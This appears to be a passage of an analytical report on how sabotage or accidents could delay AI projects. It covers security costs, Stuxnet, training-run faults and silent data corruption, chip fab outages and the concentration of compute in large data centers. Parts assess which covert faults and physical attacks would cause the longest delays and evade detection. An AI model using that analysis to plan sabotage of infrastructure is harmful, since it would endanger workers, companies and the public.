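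Whether security slows an AI project this much depends on the project's bottleneck. If researchers are already waiting for chips, another day waiting for approval doesn't delay the project. Security rules slow a project most when its pace depends on people noticing what went wrong in an experiment and telling one another. They also slow recovery from an attack when they prevent a company from renting outside computing power, which it needs as spare capacity.

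### When suspicion helps the target

The same security measures can save time if another attack comes. Suppose new checks let the owner in the example find sabotage after one month instead of three. The next attack of the same kind would then delay the project by 0.3 months instead of 0.9. If the checks slow a year-long project by 2%, they add about a quarter of a month, so they save time on average when the chance of such an attack is above roughly 40%. If they slow it by 5%, they add more than 0.6 months, which is more than they can save from a single attack. Moderate checks therefore leave the target better off and harder to attack again, but excessive ones add to the delay the attacker wanted.

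Discovering sabotage also changes whom people blame for failures. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case for law students, includes a November 2010 statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier. An Iranian engineer who had spent 2009 failing to explain the broken centrifuges could now blame a foreign enemy with enormous resources. This was encouraging news for a government deciding whether to continue, because the program's real prospects were better than its results had suggested.

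Once leaders stop suspecting that their engineers are incompetent, they may begin to suspect that some of them are disloyal. After the 2021 blackout at Natanz, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards asked whether two incidents there within a year were a sign of serious "infiltration". A hunt for traitors can divide a team more deeply than a run of bad results, and it can go on indefinitely because nobody can prove that there are no spies left.

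An AI project should be easier to confuse than a centrifuge plant in one respect, because a disappointing result doesn't look suspicious. A developer might drop a promising method after somebody secretly spoiled the experiment that tested it, and that could set the project back much more than the wasted computing time. But developers can often repeat a small experiment on different machines within days, and they can see what their competitors release. A team that has just seen a rival succeed may doubt its own people and spend weeks finding out what they did wrong, but it is unlikely to conclude that the goal is out of reach.

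## How AI training runs fail and recover

Large AI training runs break down every few hours even without sabotage, because chips fail, software crashes and network links drop. AI companies have published how often this happens and how quickly they recover, which shows how much disruption their projects already withstand.

Most of these failures cost minutes, but silent faults, which raise no alarm, can cost weeks.

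### From failure to restart

A training run proceeds in short steps. In each step, every chip works out how the model should change to fit its share of the data. The chips then combine their results and update the model before the next step begins. Because each chip has to wait for the others, one broken chip normally stops the whole run.

Developers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which training can resume. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the basic routine in a small project with 480 chips, where hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. When a server failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

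Larger companies have automated this routine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes the system used by TikTok's Chinese owner. Software checks the machines every few seconds, removes any that look faulty and activates spares that have already passed their tests. It may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because keeping thousands of chips idle while it finds out exactly which ones are faulty would waste more computing time than setting aside a few healthy machines.

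The run also has to repeat whatever it did after the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state. If a project saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure wipes out 15 minutes of work on average. ByteDance can save one after every step, which slows training by less than 1%.

### What visible failures cost

The baseline for 2024 is the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, nearly eight a day, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. More than 90% of the run's time still went to useful training. The time lost was less than 5.4 days in total, an average of under 17 minutes per interruption.

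If a training run loses an average of ten minutes to each fault and has eight faults a day, it loses 80 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or about 5.6%.

Later systems are often bigger, and some recover much faster. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware failures several times an hour in a Google run that used several data centers. Google's system drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Each failure therefore delays training by tens of seconds, rather than the ten minutes or more previously spent waiting for replacement machines.

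Restarting everything after each failure worked well for Meta at 32,000 chips but not at 100,000, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). At the larger scale, Meta estimated that something would fail every 18 minutes and each restart would take 10 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Its engineers then divided the chips into groups so that the healthy groups could keep training while the broken one restarted. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

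| Training run | Chips | Unplanned interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | about 16,000 | nearly 8 a day | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run (2025) | 9,600 | fewer than 2 a day | up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several groups of 8,960 | several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
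| Meta, largest system (2026) | about 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 44%, then 80% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because each company defines productive time differently and chooses which runs to describe. They also leave out some of the waste. About 4.5% of the steps in Google's run were repeats or rollbacks that engineers ordered while debugging the model, in addition to the 6.6% of time lost to hardware failures. At ByteDance, 17% of incidents were engineers stopping a job to change its code or data.

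A saboteur who caused only visible failures would need many of them to delay a run much. A run that needs 90 days of productive computing takes about 95 days at 95% productive time and 100 days at 90%, so doubling the lost time would delay it by about five days. ByteDance calculates this percentage hour by hour, so its engineers would probably soon ask why it had fallen. Stuxnet's makers faced the same limit at Natanz, where frequent visible failures would also have drawn attention.

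The very largest runs have less margin for extra failures. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, doubling the failure rate would have stopped Meta's 100,000-chip system altogether, because the next failure would have come before the restart finished. If each failure stalled training for only three minutes, the doubled rate would still leave about two-thirds of the time for training.

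### Chips that miscalculate

Engineers at ByteDance usually learn of a visible failure within about a minute and find the faulty machine in another two to 15 minutes. More than a tenth of the company's incidents gave no clear signal. In one, a job hung, and engineers took over an hour and a half to find out why. In another, a chip was miscalculating, and engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to identify the machine.

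Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. At the end of the training step, the system combines that number with the results from all the other chips, so the error enters the whole model and becomes very hard to trace.

These faults are rare on any one chip but routine in a large run. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google expected one to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3 training to them, or one every nine days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes checks built into ByteDance's training jobs, which found 18 incidents on 13 chips in 35 million chip-hours. At that rate, a run with 10,000 chips would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so without the checks ByteDance might never have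 known about the other 15.

Ordinary testing gives little protection against defective chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective chips from ByteDance's data centers and reports that standard tests miss over 60% of such chips. Some chips failed only on particular calculations with particular numbers, while their temperatures and error counts looked normal. About 40% of the faults appeared roughly a year after installation, so even thorough testing of new chips would not have caught them.

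One case shows why the cause of a failure is so hard to find. Engineers saw a sudden jump in the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training. When they restarted from the same checkpoint, the loss jumped again. The third and fourth attempts ran normally, but the jump returned in the fifth and sixth, at different points. A software bug would normally cause a jump at the same point every time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a chip was defective.

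Most engineers suspect their own software first. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for bugs that don't exist. Diagnosis was also slow at Meta, which traced 37 interruptions in its 32,000-chip job to seven servers after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, the visible damage was in 32 of the model's two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

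By the Gemini 2.5 run, Google had cut the time it needed to find a miscalculating chip from many hours to a few minutes, by immediately repeating any suspicious step and comparing the results. The system repeated 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a further check in Google's Ironwood chips, which repeat a random sample of calculations when part of the circuit would otherwise be idle. This has exposed defective chips that had passed every other test.

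ByteDance now has two halves of its system process the same data and looks for where their results diverge. This cut the time to diagnose a fault from days to under an hour. Such comparisons are good at finding a machine that calculates differently from its neighbors, but they help less when all the machines are correctly following the same flawed instructions.

### Three silent faults at Anthropic

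Software changes can also lower quality for weeks before anyone finds the cause. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why its Claude models had been giving worse answers since August.

| Problem | Cause | Began | Main fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | routing error | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Foreign characters and obvious coding errors in answers | wrong server settings | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
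| The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | new code exposed an older bug | 25 or 26 August | 4–12 September | 9–18 days |

The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Users had been complaining since early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic started investigating only in late August, so most of the 30 days passed before anyone was looking for a cause.

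The company's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. A workaround had hidden the third bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

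All three bugs affected how Anthropic ran finished models, not how it trained them. The models were undamaged, so answers improved once engineers undid the changes. A similar fault during training could be harder to catch, because a model in training has no customers to report problems. The fault could also do lasting damage to the model.

### How a silent fault can cost weeks

A visible failure destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint, but a silent fault can spoil all the training done after it begins. If engineers discover the fault after 20 days and have to return to a checkpoint saved before it began, they lose 20 days of training. It would take 2,880 visible failures, each destroying ten minutes of work, to lose as much. At eight failures a day, that would take nearly a year. The engineers lose even more time if the run stands idle while they look for the cause.

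Many silent faults do much less harm than that. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. The errors that disturb training most at first do not necessarily do the most harm. Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%. The loss differed by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. This tolerance protects the model from small errors but also makes them harder to detect. When the researchers compared detection methods, watching the loss caught only 16% of injected errors.

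Developers can also compare a run with a forecast. They train a series of small models first, measure how results improve with size, and predict how well the large model should be doing at each stage. A clear shortfall gives them a reason to investigate long before the run ends. But the forecast has a margin of error, so developers may attribute a small shortfall to chance. If they can't distinguish a healthy run from one that wastes 5% of its work, a fault of that size could go unnoticed through a 90-day run, but it would waste only four and a half days of work. To cause a delay of several weeks, a fault has to do serious damage that doesn't show up in the measurements developers watch.

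Parallel experiments also limit the loss, because most of them can continue while one run is down. Running similar experiments on different machines helps catch problems, because people notice when a second team can't reproduce a result. Parallel experiments help less when everybody is waiting for the final run.

A project could lose much more work if it can't trust its saved copies of the model. Saving a copy after every step helps a lot after a crash, but after a silent fault, all the recent copies may contain the same error. The project then needs a copy from before the fault began. The K2 team planned to save 360 checkpoints over its run, which would give engineers many earlier copies to return to.

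Suppose a project has one copy from each of the past 40 days and learns that a fault began somewhere in that period. If a one-day test can tell a sound copy from a damaged one, engineers can test the middle copy, rule out half the copies, and repeat with the rest. They will find the last sound copy in six days at most, or in one day if they have enough chips to test all the copies at once. Without a reliable test, they may go back the full 40 days even if the fault began only 20 days ago. Managers who suspected sabotage would have more reason to do this, because they would also distrust copies that looked fine.

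Finding a rare fault can take far more computing than repairing the damage. Zheng and colleagues consider a chip whose error appears in only one of every 10,000 repetitions. They estimate that repeating the spoiled training would take about 1.5% of the computing for a full run, while finding the chip with the older method of repeating the work would take nearly three full runs' worth. A company could spread that search across other machines, so it would not necessarily triple the length of the project, but it would use computing power that researchers wanted for something else.

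### How deliberate faults would differ

Accidental faults don't adapt to avoid discovery. Every silent fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed came back on the same chip, after anywhere from seconds to days, so removing the chip solved the problem. ByteDance found 13 incidents in the first half of the study and five in the second. An attacker could respond to the same search by changing its methods or pausing until the search ended. Deliberate sabotage would therefore probably take longer to detect than the faults in these studies.

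Repair times are a better guide, because once engineers know what is wrong and have a sound checkpoint, restarting takes about the same time whether or not the fault was deliberate. However, the published recoveries took place with power, buildings and most of the machines intact. ByteDance assumes that machines fail independently when it decides how many spares to keep, and it keeps four for a job with 1,024 machines. If many machines failed together, the company would have to find replacements or move the work to another site.

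In other ways, accidents are more dangerous than saboteurs. A chip can wear out anywhere, but an attacker has to gain access and keep it undetected. Companies' checks for worn-out chips have improved a great deal since 2024, and they would also catch some deliberate errors. An attacker who spent years preparing, as Stuxnet's makers did, might find that the target had started comparing results it used to accept without checking.

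Accidents also happen at random, while an attacker could choose the training run that the rest of the project was waiting for. But the attacker would need to know which run that was, and the Allies' attacks on Germany's heavy water supply in World War II show how easy it is to choose the wrong target.

Nobody knows how long the average silent fault lasts, because the studies include only faults that someone eventually found. ByteDance looked for faults that its new checks had missed and found one more defective chip. Lei and colleagues acknowledge there may have been others.

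## What chip factory outages show about fragile production

An AI developer can restart a training run within minutes because it keeps spare machines. The chips in those machines come from factories called fabs, where a power cut lasting minutes can stop production for weeks. Since 2018, fires, earthquakes, a computer virus and a bad batch of chemicals have interrupted production at some of the world's largest fabs. The owners' reports show how long recovery took and why a fab can lose a month's output without delaying an AI project by a month.

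### Why a short interruption can stop a fab for weeks

A fab builds chips layer by layer on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are later cut into separate chips. According to a reader's comment on Shilov's *Western Digital* (2019), one flash memory wafer takes over 400 steps and about three months. The process needs almost dust-free air, extremely pure chemicals and constant power, and stopping mid-step can ruin the wafer. The economist Mark Williams, quoted in Fortune (2024), says chipmakers carry out "the most precise manufacturing processes of any industry".

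On 15 June 2019, a 13-minute power cut in part of the Japanese city of Yokkaichi hit a huge flash memory complex that Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) ran with the American company Western Digital. Reuters' *Toshiba Memory posts first-quarter loss on plant suspension, chip downturn* (2019) reports that output stopped for a month. Toshiba Memory's *Financial Results* (2019) reports that the outage affected only some operations and that most equipment was working again by mid-July.

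A chip factory needs time to recover after its power returns. In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas forced Samsung to shut its fab in Austin. KED Global reported that the utility had warned Samsung in advance, giving it time to prepare. Kim (2021), in *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*, reports that the shutdown still affected about 71,000 wafers. Asia Economy's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Shutdown 'Prolonged'* reports that the fab stayed closed after power and water had returned because inspections took a long time.

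Early estimates of the damage at Austin were wrong in both directions. A Samsung official told KED Global that the shutdown had done no significant harm. Later, an analyst quoted by Asia Economy expected losses of about 1 trillion won if the fab returned to normal around May. The fab reached 90% of capacity on 31 March, and Samsung put the damage at 300 to 400 billion won. An attacker is unlikely to predict how long a fab will be down if its owner can't.

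### How long the fabs took to recover

| Outage | Interruption | Time to full output | Product lost | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC virus, August 2018 | up to 3 days | 3 days | about 3% of a quarter's sales, delayed | some shipments a quarter late |
| TSMC chemical contamination, January 2019 | no general shutdown reported | replacement wafers due the next quarter | 10,000–30,000 wafers, according to press reports | $550 million of sales a quarter late |
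| Yokkaichi power cut, June 2019 | 13 minutes without power, about a month without output | nearly all equipment normal after 6–7 weeks | 6 exabytes of flash memory (Western Digital's share) | little at first, higher prices later |
| Samsung Austin, February 2021 | about 6 weeks | 90% after 43 days | 71,000 wafers affected | worsened a global chip shortage |
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | 29 days | 97 days | about a quarter of unfinished products | normal shipments expected after about 4 months |
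| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | hours to 3 days | 3 days | NT$3 billion in losses at TSMC | most lost output due back within the quarter |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | a few days | a few days | NT$5.3 billion in losses at TSMC | TSMC's forecast for the year unchanged |
| Intel explosion in Israel, October 2026 | about 2 weeks | unknown in early November | about $600 million in sales | fewer server processors into early 2027 |

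Most of these figures come from the fabs' owners, who want to reassure customers and investors and don't all measure recovery the same way. But they have to ship the chips they promise, so they can't hide a lengthy outage for long. In every case with a known recovery time, the fab was back at or near full output within about three months.

Serious accidents also get more news coverage. Several fires in 2026 did little harm. The Taiwanese chipmaker Vanguard reported that an August fire hardly affected its operations, according to Focus Taiwan's *Operations little affected by fire at Taoyuan plant* (2026). After a worse fire in July, an Italian plant that makes blank silicon wafers had only partly restarted eight weeks later, although Chen (2026) reports in *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production* that this was slightly ahead of schedule.

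### Lost wafers, machines and buildings

A chip factory can replace ruined wafers fairly quickly if its machines still work. In January 2019 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, discovered that a supplier's chemical had contaminated wafers in one of its factories. It found the problem only because the wafers yielded fewer good chips than usual, much as AI engineers may discover a silent fault only through poor results. TSMC (2019) expected to lose about $550 million in sales that quarter but make it up in the next, and expected the accident to reduce its gross margin for the year by only 0.2 percentage points.

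TSMC recovered even faster from the 2018 virus, the accident on the list that most resembles a cyberattack. Staff introduced the virus by mistake while installing a new machine. TSMC (2018) reported two days later that about 80% of the affected machines were working again, and the rest followed the next day. Recovery from a deliberate attack would probably take longer than three days, because nobody had designed this virus to stay hidden in a chip factory.

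Damaged machines take longer to replace. The 2021 fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that supplies chips to carmakers, burned about 5% of one clean room and 2% of its machines, but it stopped the whole production line because every wafer has to go through all the steps. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) raised the number of affected machines from 11 to 23 and reported that about three-quarters of the unfinished products had survived.

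Production at Renesas restarted after 29 days, at just under 10% of capacity. In *UPDATE 6* (2021), Renesas expected a full recovery by the end of May, but the fab did not fully recover until 24 June, after waiting for wafer-polishing machines. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), shipments would take until about the third week of July to return to normal, because new wafers still had to pass through the rest of the line.

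Up to 1,600 people a day from builders, suppliers, partner companies and equipment manufacturers helped Renesas recover from the fire (Renesas, 2021). The company also estimated that it or other companies could make about two-thirds of the fab's products elsewhere. A Chinese fab cut off from foreign equipment by export controls couldn't count on that much help, and might take far longer to recover from a similar fire.

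None of these accidents destroyed a leading-edge fab or its rarest machines, the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these tools. In April 2024 TSMC had just raised the last steel beam of its second fab in Arizona and planned to start volume production there in 2028. If a destroyed fab took as long to equip and bring into use, its output would be lost for about four years, plus the time needed to put up the building. Because no accident has come close to destroying several such fabs, estimates of the effects have to rest on models.

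### Why an outage reaches an AI project late

When a fab stops, AI chips already in data centers keep working. The developer loses only new chips, and deliveries continue for a while because chips that left the fab before the outage are still being packaged, tested, built into servers, shipped and installed. Suppliers may also have finished chips in stock.

The Intel explosion shows part of this lag. It killed two workers on 14 October 2026 and shut the fab for about two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reports that Intel expects to lose about $600 million in sales over two quarters. According to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026), about $300 million of that falls in the last quarter of 2026, so the other half comes only in 2027. The fab makes server processors, which AI servers need alongside their AI chips. The explosion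 is therefore more relevant to AI than the Renesas fire, though it did not interrupt production of AI chips themselves.

To estimate roughly how much a gap in chip deliveries could delay a project, suppose a developer's compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, and its progress depends entirely on compute. Suppose also that three months after an accident at a fab, all deliveries of new chips stop for a month. They then resume at the old pace, and the supplier never makes up the missed deliveries.

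- A project due within three months of the accident isn't delayed.
- A project due after six months finishes about eight days late.
- A project due after a year finishes about 19 days late.

The delay is shorter than the halt because the developer keeps working with the chips it has. If deliveries stopped for three months instead of one, the year-long project would finish about eight weeks late. That would matter in a close race, but this estimate assumes that one outage cuts off every new chip, that nobody finds a substitute, and that the data centers are ready. If the developer is still waiting for buildings or power, chips that arrive a month late may not delay the project.

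Suppliers can also shorten the gap by moving chips from one customer to another. After the 2019 contamination, Wccftech guessed in *TSMC $550 Million Blunder Destroyed Thousands Of NVIDIA GPU Wafers* that Nvidia would get priority because it was an important customer. Wccftech had no inside information, but the reasoning is sensible. AI companies will usually pay more for a scarce chip than a maker of cheap phones can, so an outage may hurt the phone maker first even if the attacker was aiming at AI.

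An outage may also stop production of chips that AI developers don't use. Samsung's two Austin fabs made about 5% of the world's output of the largest standard wafers, according to a news report reproduced by UC Davis, but an analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) thought the fabs were too old to be making chips for Nvidia. Losing six weeks of that output worsened a worldwide chip shortage but probably had little effect on AI research.

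### Whether the memory shortage has removed the cushion

The Yokkaichi power cut came when the world had too much flash memory. Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes, believed to be around half its normal quarterly supply, mostly between July and September. Yet revenue at Toshiba Memory rose 12% that quarter from the one before, according to figures in StorageNewsletter's *Kioxia* (2020). Toshiba Memory probably sold from stock. Customers felt the loss later, when shortages helped push prices back up.

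Memory chips are scarce now. Kioxia was losing money in 2019, but strong AI demand more than doubled its profit in the year to March 2026, according to RTTNews' *Kioxia Holdings FY Profit More-than Doubles On AI Demand*. Because buyers are competing for everything the fabs can make, existing stock is much less likely to cover a month of lost output than it was in 2019.

The shortage has also made it harder to catch up after an accident. TSMC could replace its contaminated wafers within a quarter because it had spare capacity. A fab that already runs at full capacity can't make up lost output until it adds machines. Intel was in this position before the explosion. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* that the fab's manufacturing process was already short of capacity.

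A smaller accident raised the same worry that October, when a fire broke out at Episil, a Taiwanese company that prepares wafers for chipmakers. Huang (2026) warned in *fire at Episil threatens tight epitaxial wafer supply* that Episil's customers had little capacity of their own to fall back on. But Huang (2026) later reported in *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* that the plant accounted for less than 10% of the company's output and that its main lines were due to restart within two weeks.

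Most of the unsold stock has probably gone. AI companies can still outbid other buyers, but they can't use memory made for phones. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. Manufacturers can switch production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but that takes time and suitable equipment. An outage in ordinary memory would therefore probably affect mostly phones and computers, while one in high-bandwidth memory could delay AI chips within months.

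### Where production is most concentrated

An AI chip depends on three kinds of manufacturing that few companies can do well: leading-edge processors, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins the two. TSMC leads in processors and packaging. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that "almost all the AI innovators are working with TSMC". Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, so a single event could affect many of them.

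Several earthquakes have shown how quickly TSMC can restart its factories. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, TSMC had over 70% of its machines working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost the company more, partly because of its aftershocks. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that normal production still resumed within a few days. But TSMC designs and drills for earthquakes, and in 2024 it kept its power and suffered no structural damage, so these recoveries don't show that it could recover as quickly from something it hadn't prepared for.

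TSMC also had a large reserve in 2024, because in an emergency it could have switched some of its capacity from other chips to AI. It expected AI processors for servers to bring in only a little over a tenth of that year's revenue, and some of the rest came from phone and computer chips made with similar processes. The reserve shrinks as AI takes a larger share of production.

Packaging may be easier to duplicate than a leading-edge fab. TSMC planned to spend 70–80% of its 2024 investment budget on its most advanced manufacturing processes, and about 10% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. But a packaging shortage can still limit the supply of AI processors, because developers can't use a chip until it has been packaged.

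Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Production is less concentrated than it is for leading-edge processors, but if all three are running at full capacity, two can't make up for an outage at the third. In June 2026, SK Hynix had two fires in less than two weeks at its campus in Cheongju, South Korea. Tsai (2026), in *Second fire in less than two weeks*, reports that the second disrupted operations at a key memory site and led to the evacuation of thousands of workers. By contrast, after the 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, Evertiq reported that Micron's memory plants there should recover completely within days.

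### Damage to the attacker's own supply

An attacker who stopped a shared supplier could end up short of chips too. *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* (2019) lists both the American chip designer Nvidia and HiSilicon, the chip division of China's Huawei, among the companies reportedly affected by the 2019 batch of contaminated chemicals. Higher prices also spread the harm to every memory buyer, including companies in the attacker's own country.

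This dependence has become less equal since 2019. American export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC and pushed China to make more of its own AI chips. China would therefore lose less from an outage at TSMC than the United States. It would still lose something, because Chinese AI companies also want Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes. An attack on a Taiwanese company would also bring a third government into the dispute.

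Few American AI developers depend on China's domestic fabs, so the United States would have less reason to worry about its own supply if those fabs stopped producing. As China replaces foreign suppliers with its own, it becomes less exposed to accidents and pressure abroad, but it loses some of the protection that comes from sharing a supplier with the United States.

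## Large AI campuses, dispersed computing and spare capacity

A data center outage stops chips that an AI developer is already using, sometimes hundreds of thousands at once, while a fab outage affects chips it has not yet received. The damage to the project depends on how much of the developer's compute is at that data center and whether the developer can move the work elsewhere.

### The largest campuses

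Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. It treats buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. The five largest in its November 2026 ranking are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
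|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These numbers are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

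A campus this size does many jobs at once, often for several companies. Stopping Colossus 2 would hurt SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but also Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Fairwater Atlanta, at about half its present size, could complete 23 training runs a month, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Stopping such a site would interrupt a great deal of work, but much of it might be unrelated to the project the attacker wanted to delay.

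### How much of a company one site holds

Some developers depend on a single site far more than others. Epoch AI has published company totals only up to the end of 2025, so the table below compares each developer's total with the largest site Epoch tracked for it around then.

| Developer | Largest tracked site | Compute at the site | Developer's total | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 (equal) | 280,000 each | 615,000 | about 45% each |
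| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1,190,000 | about 40% |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | up to 370,000 | 1,743,000 | up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | New Albany | up to 210,000 | 1,583,000 | up to 13% |

The last two shares are upper limits because Microsoft also uses Fairwater Atlanta and Google may use New Albany for other work. Anthropic's total could be between 842,000 and 1.7 million, so New Carlisle's share could have been between 27% and 56%. Meta is not included because its Prometheus site grew from 92,000 to 410,000 between mid-October and mid-January, so any figure for its share on a given day in between would be a guess.

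Anthropic's computing has become less concentrated since then. Its sites have grown very fast, but its total capacity has grown faster than its largest site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. If those forecasts are right, New Carlisle will have 17–21% of Anthropic's power and Abilene 14–16% of OpenAI's.

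A country depends far less on any single site. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple in 2026. After that growth, Colossus 2 would have about 3% of the world's AI compute.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated each building's power from the cooling equipment visible on its roof, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer what chips were probably inside. They put the campus at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2 when they wrote, but Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 later in November, which lowers the share to between 5% and 6%.

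Horinger has about a seventh of Colossus 2's power but only an eighteenth of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, which perform about three-quarters as well as an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 perform about two and a half times as well as an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

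Sabotaging Horinger would affect only a small part of China's AI compute, even though the site is one of the largest in the country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. Horinger would account for about 8% of that, and a smaller share of the current total. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed it, and their search may have missed others.

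But the Horinger campus would be harder for China to replace if it were destroyed. By August, the campus had used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, and export controls limit how many better chips China can buy instead.

### How long a damaged campus might be out of action

Nobody can hide or move a campus that uses as much electricity as a city. Its chips also depend on shared power and cooling, so a failure in either can stop thousands of working machines. The owner may then have to wait for large electrical equipment that manufacturers build to order.

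In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) describe touring an AI data center in November 2024 with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals, who judged that a cheap attack could destroy a key component. Harris and Harris asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get the facility, worth about $2 billion, back online, and he or she replied, "A year? Six months at least." They add that many critical components are on back-order for several years, and conclude that an attack on an unprotected site could set the United States back by months or even years in a race with China.

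The estimate comes from one person's spoken answer about one site, and outsiders can't check it because the published version blacks out the explanation that followed. The head of security presumably knew the building well, but Samsung presumably knew its Austin fab well too, and some early estimates of the damage there were too high and others too low. Harris and Harris are also arguing for much more spending on security. But they report two facts that weaken their warning. Simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest forms of the attack, and special government powers could shorten the wait for parts considerably.

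The speed of campus construction is another reason to doubt that a company would need a year to replace one component, unless it can't get the component. Epoch AI recorded no working compute at Colossus 2 in late February 2025 and 280,000 H100 equivalents on 19 October, less than eight months later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the usual time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. However, builders order scarce equipment long in advance, while the victim of an attack has to order it afterwards. The victim could take parts from a campus still under construction, which would repair the damaged site sooner but delay the new one.

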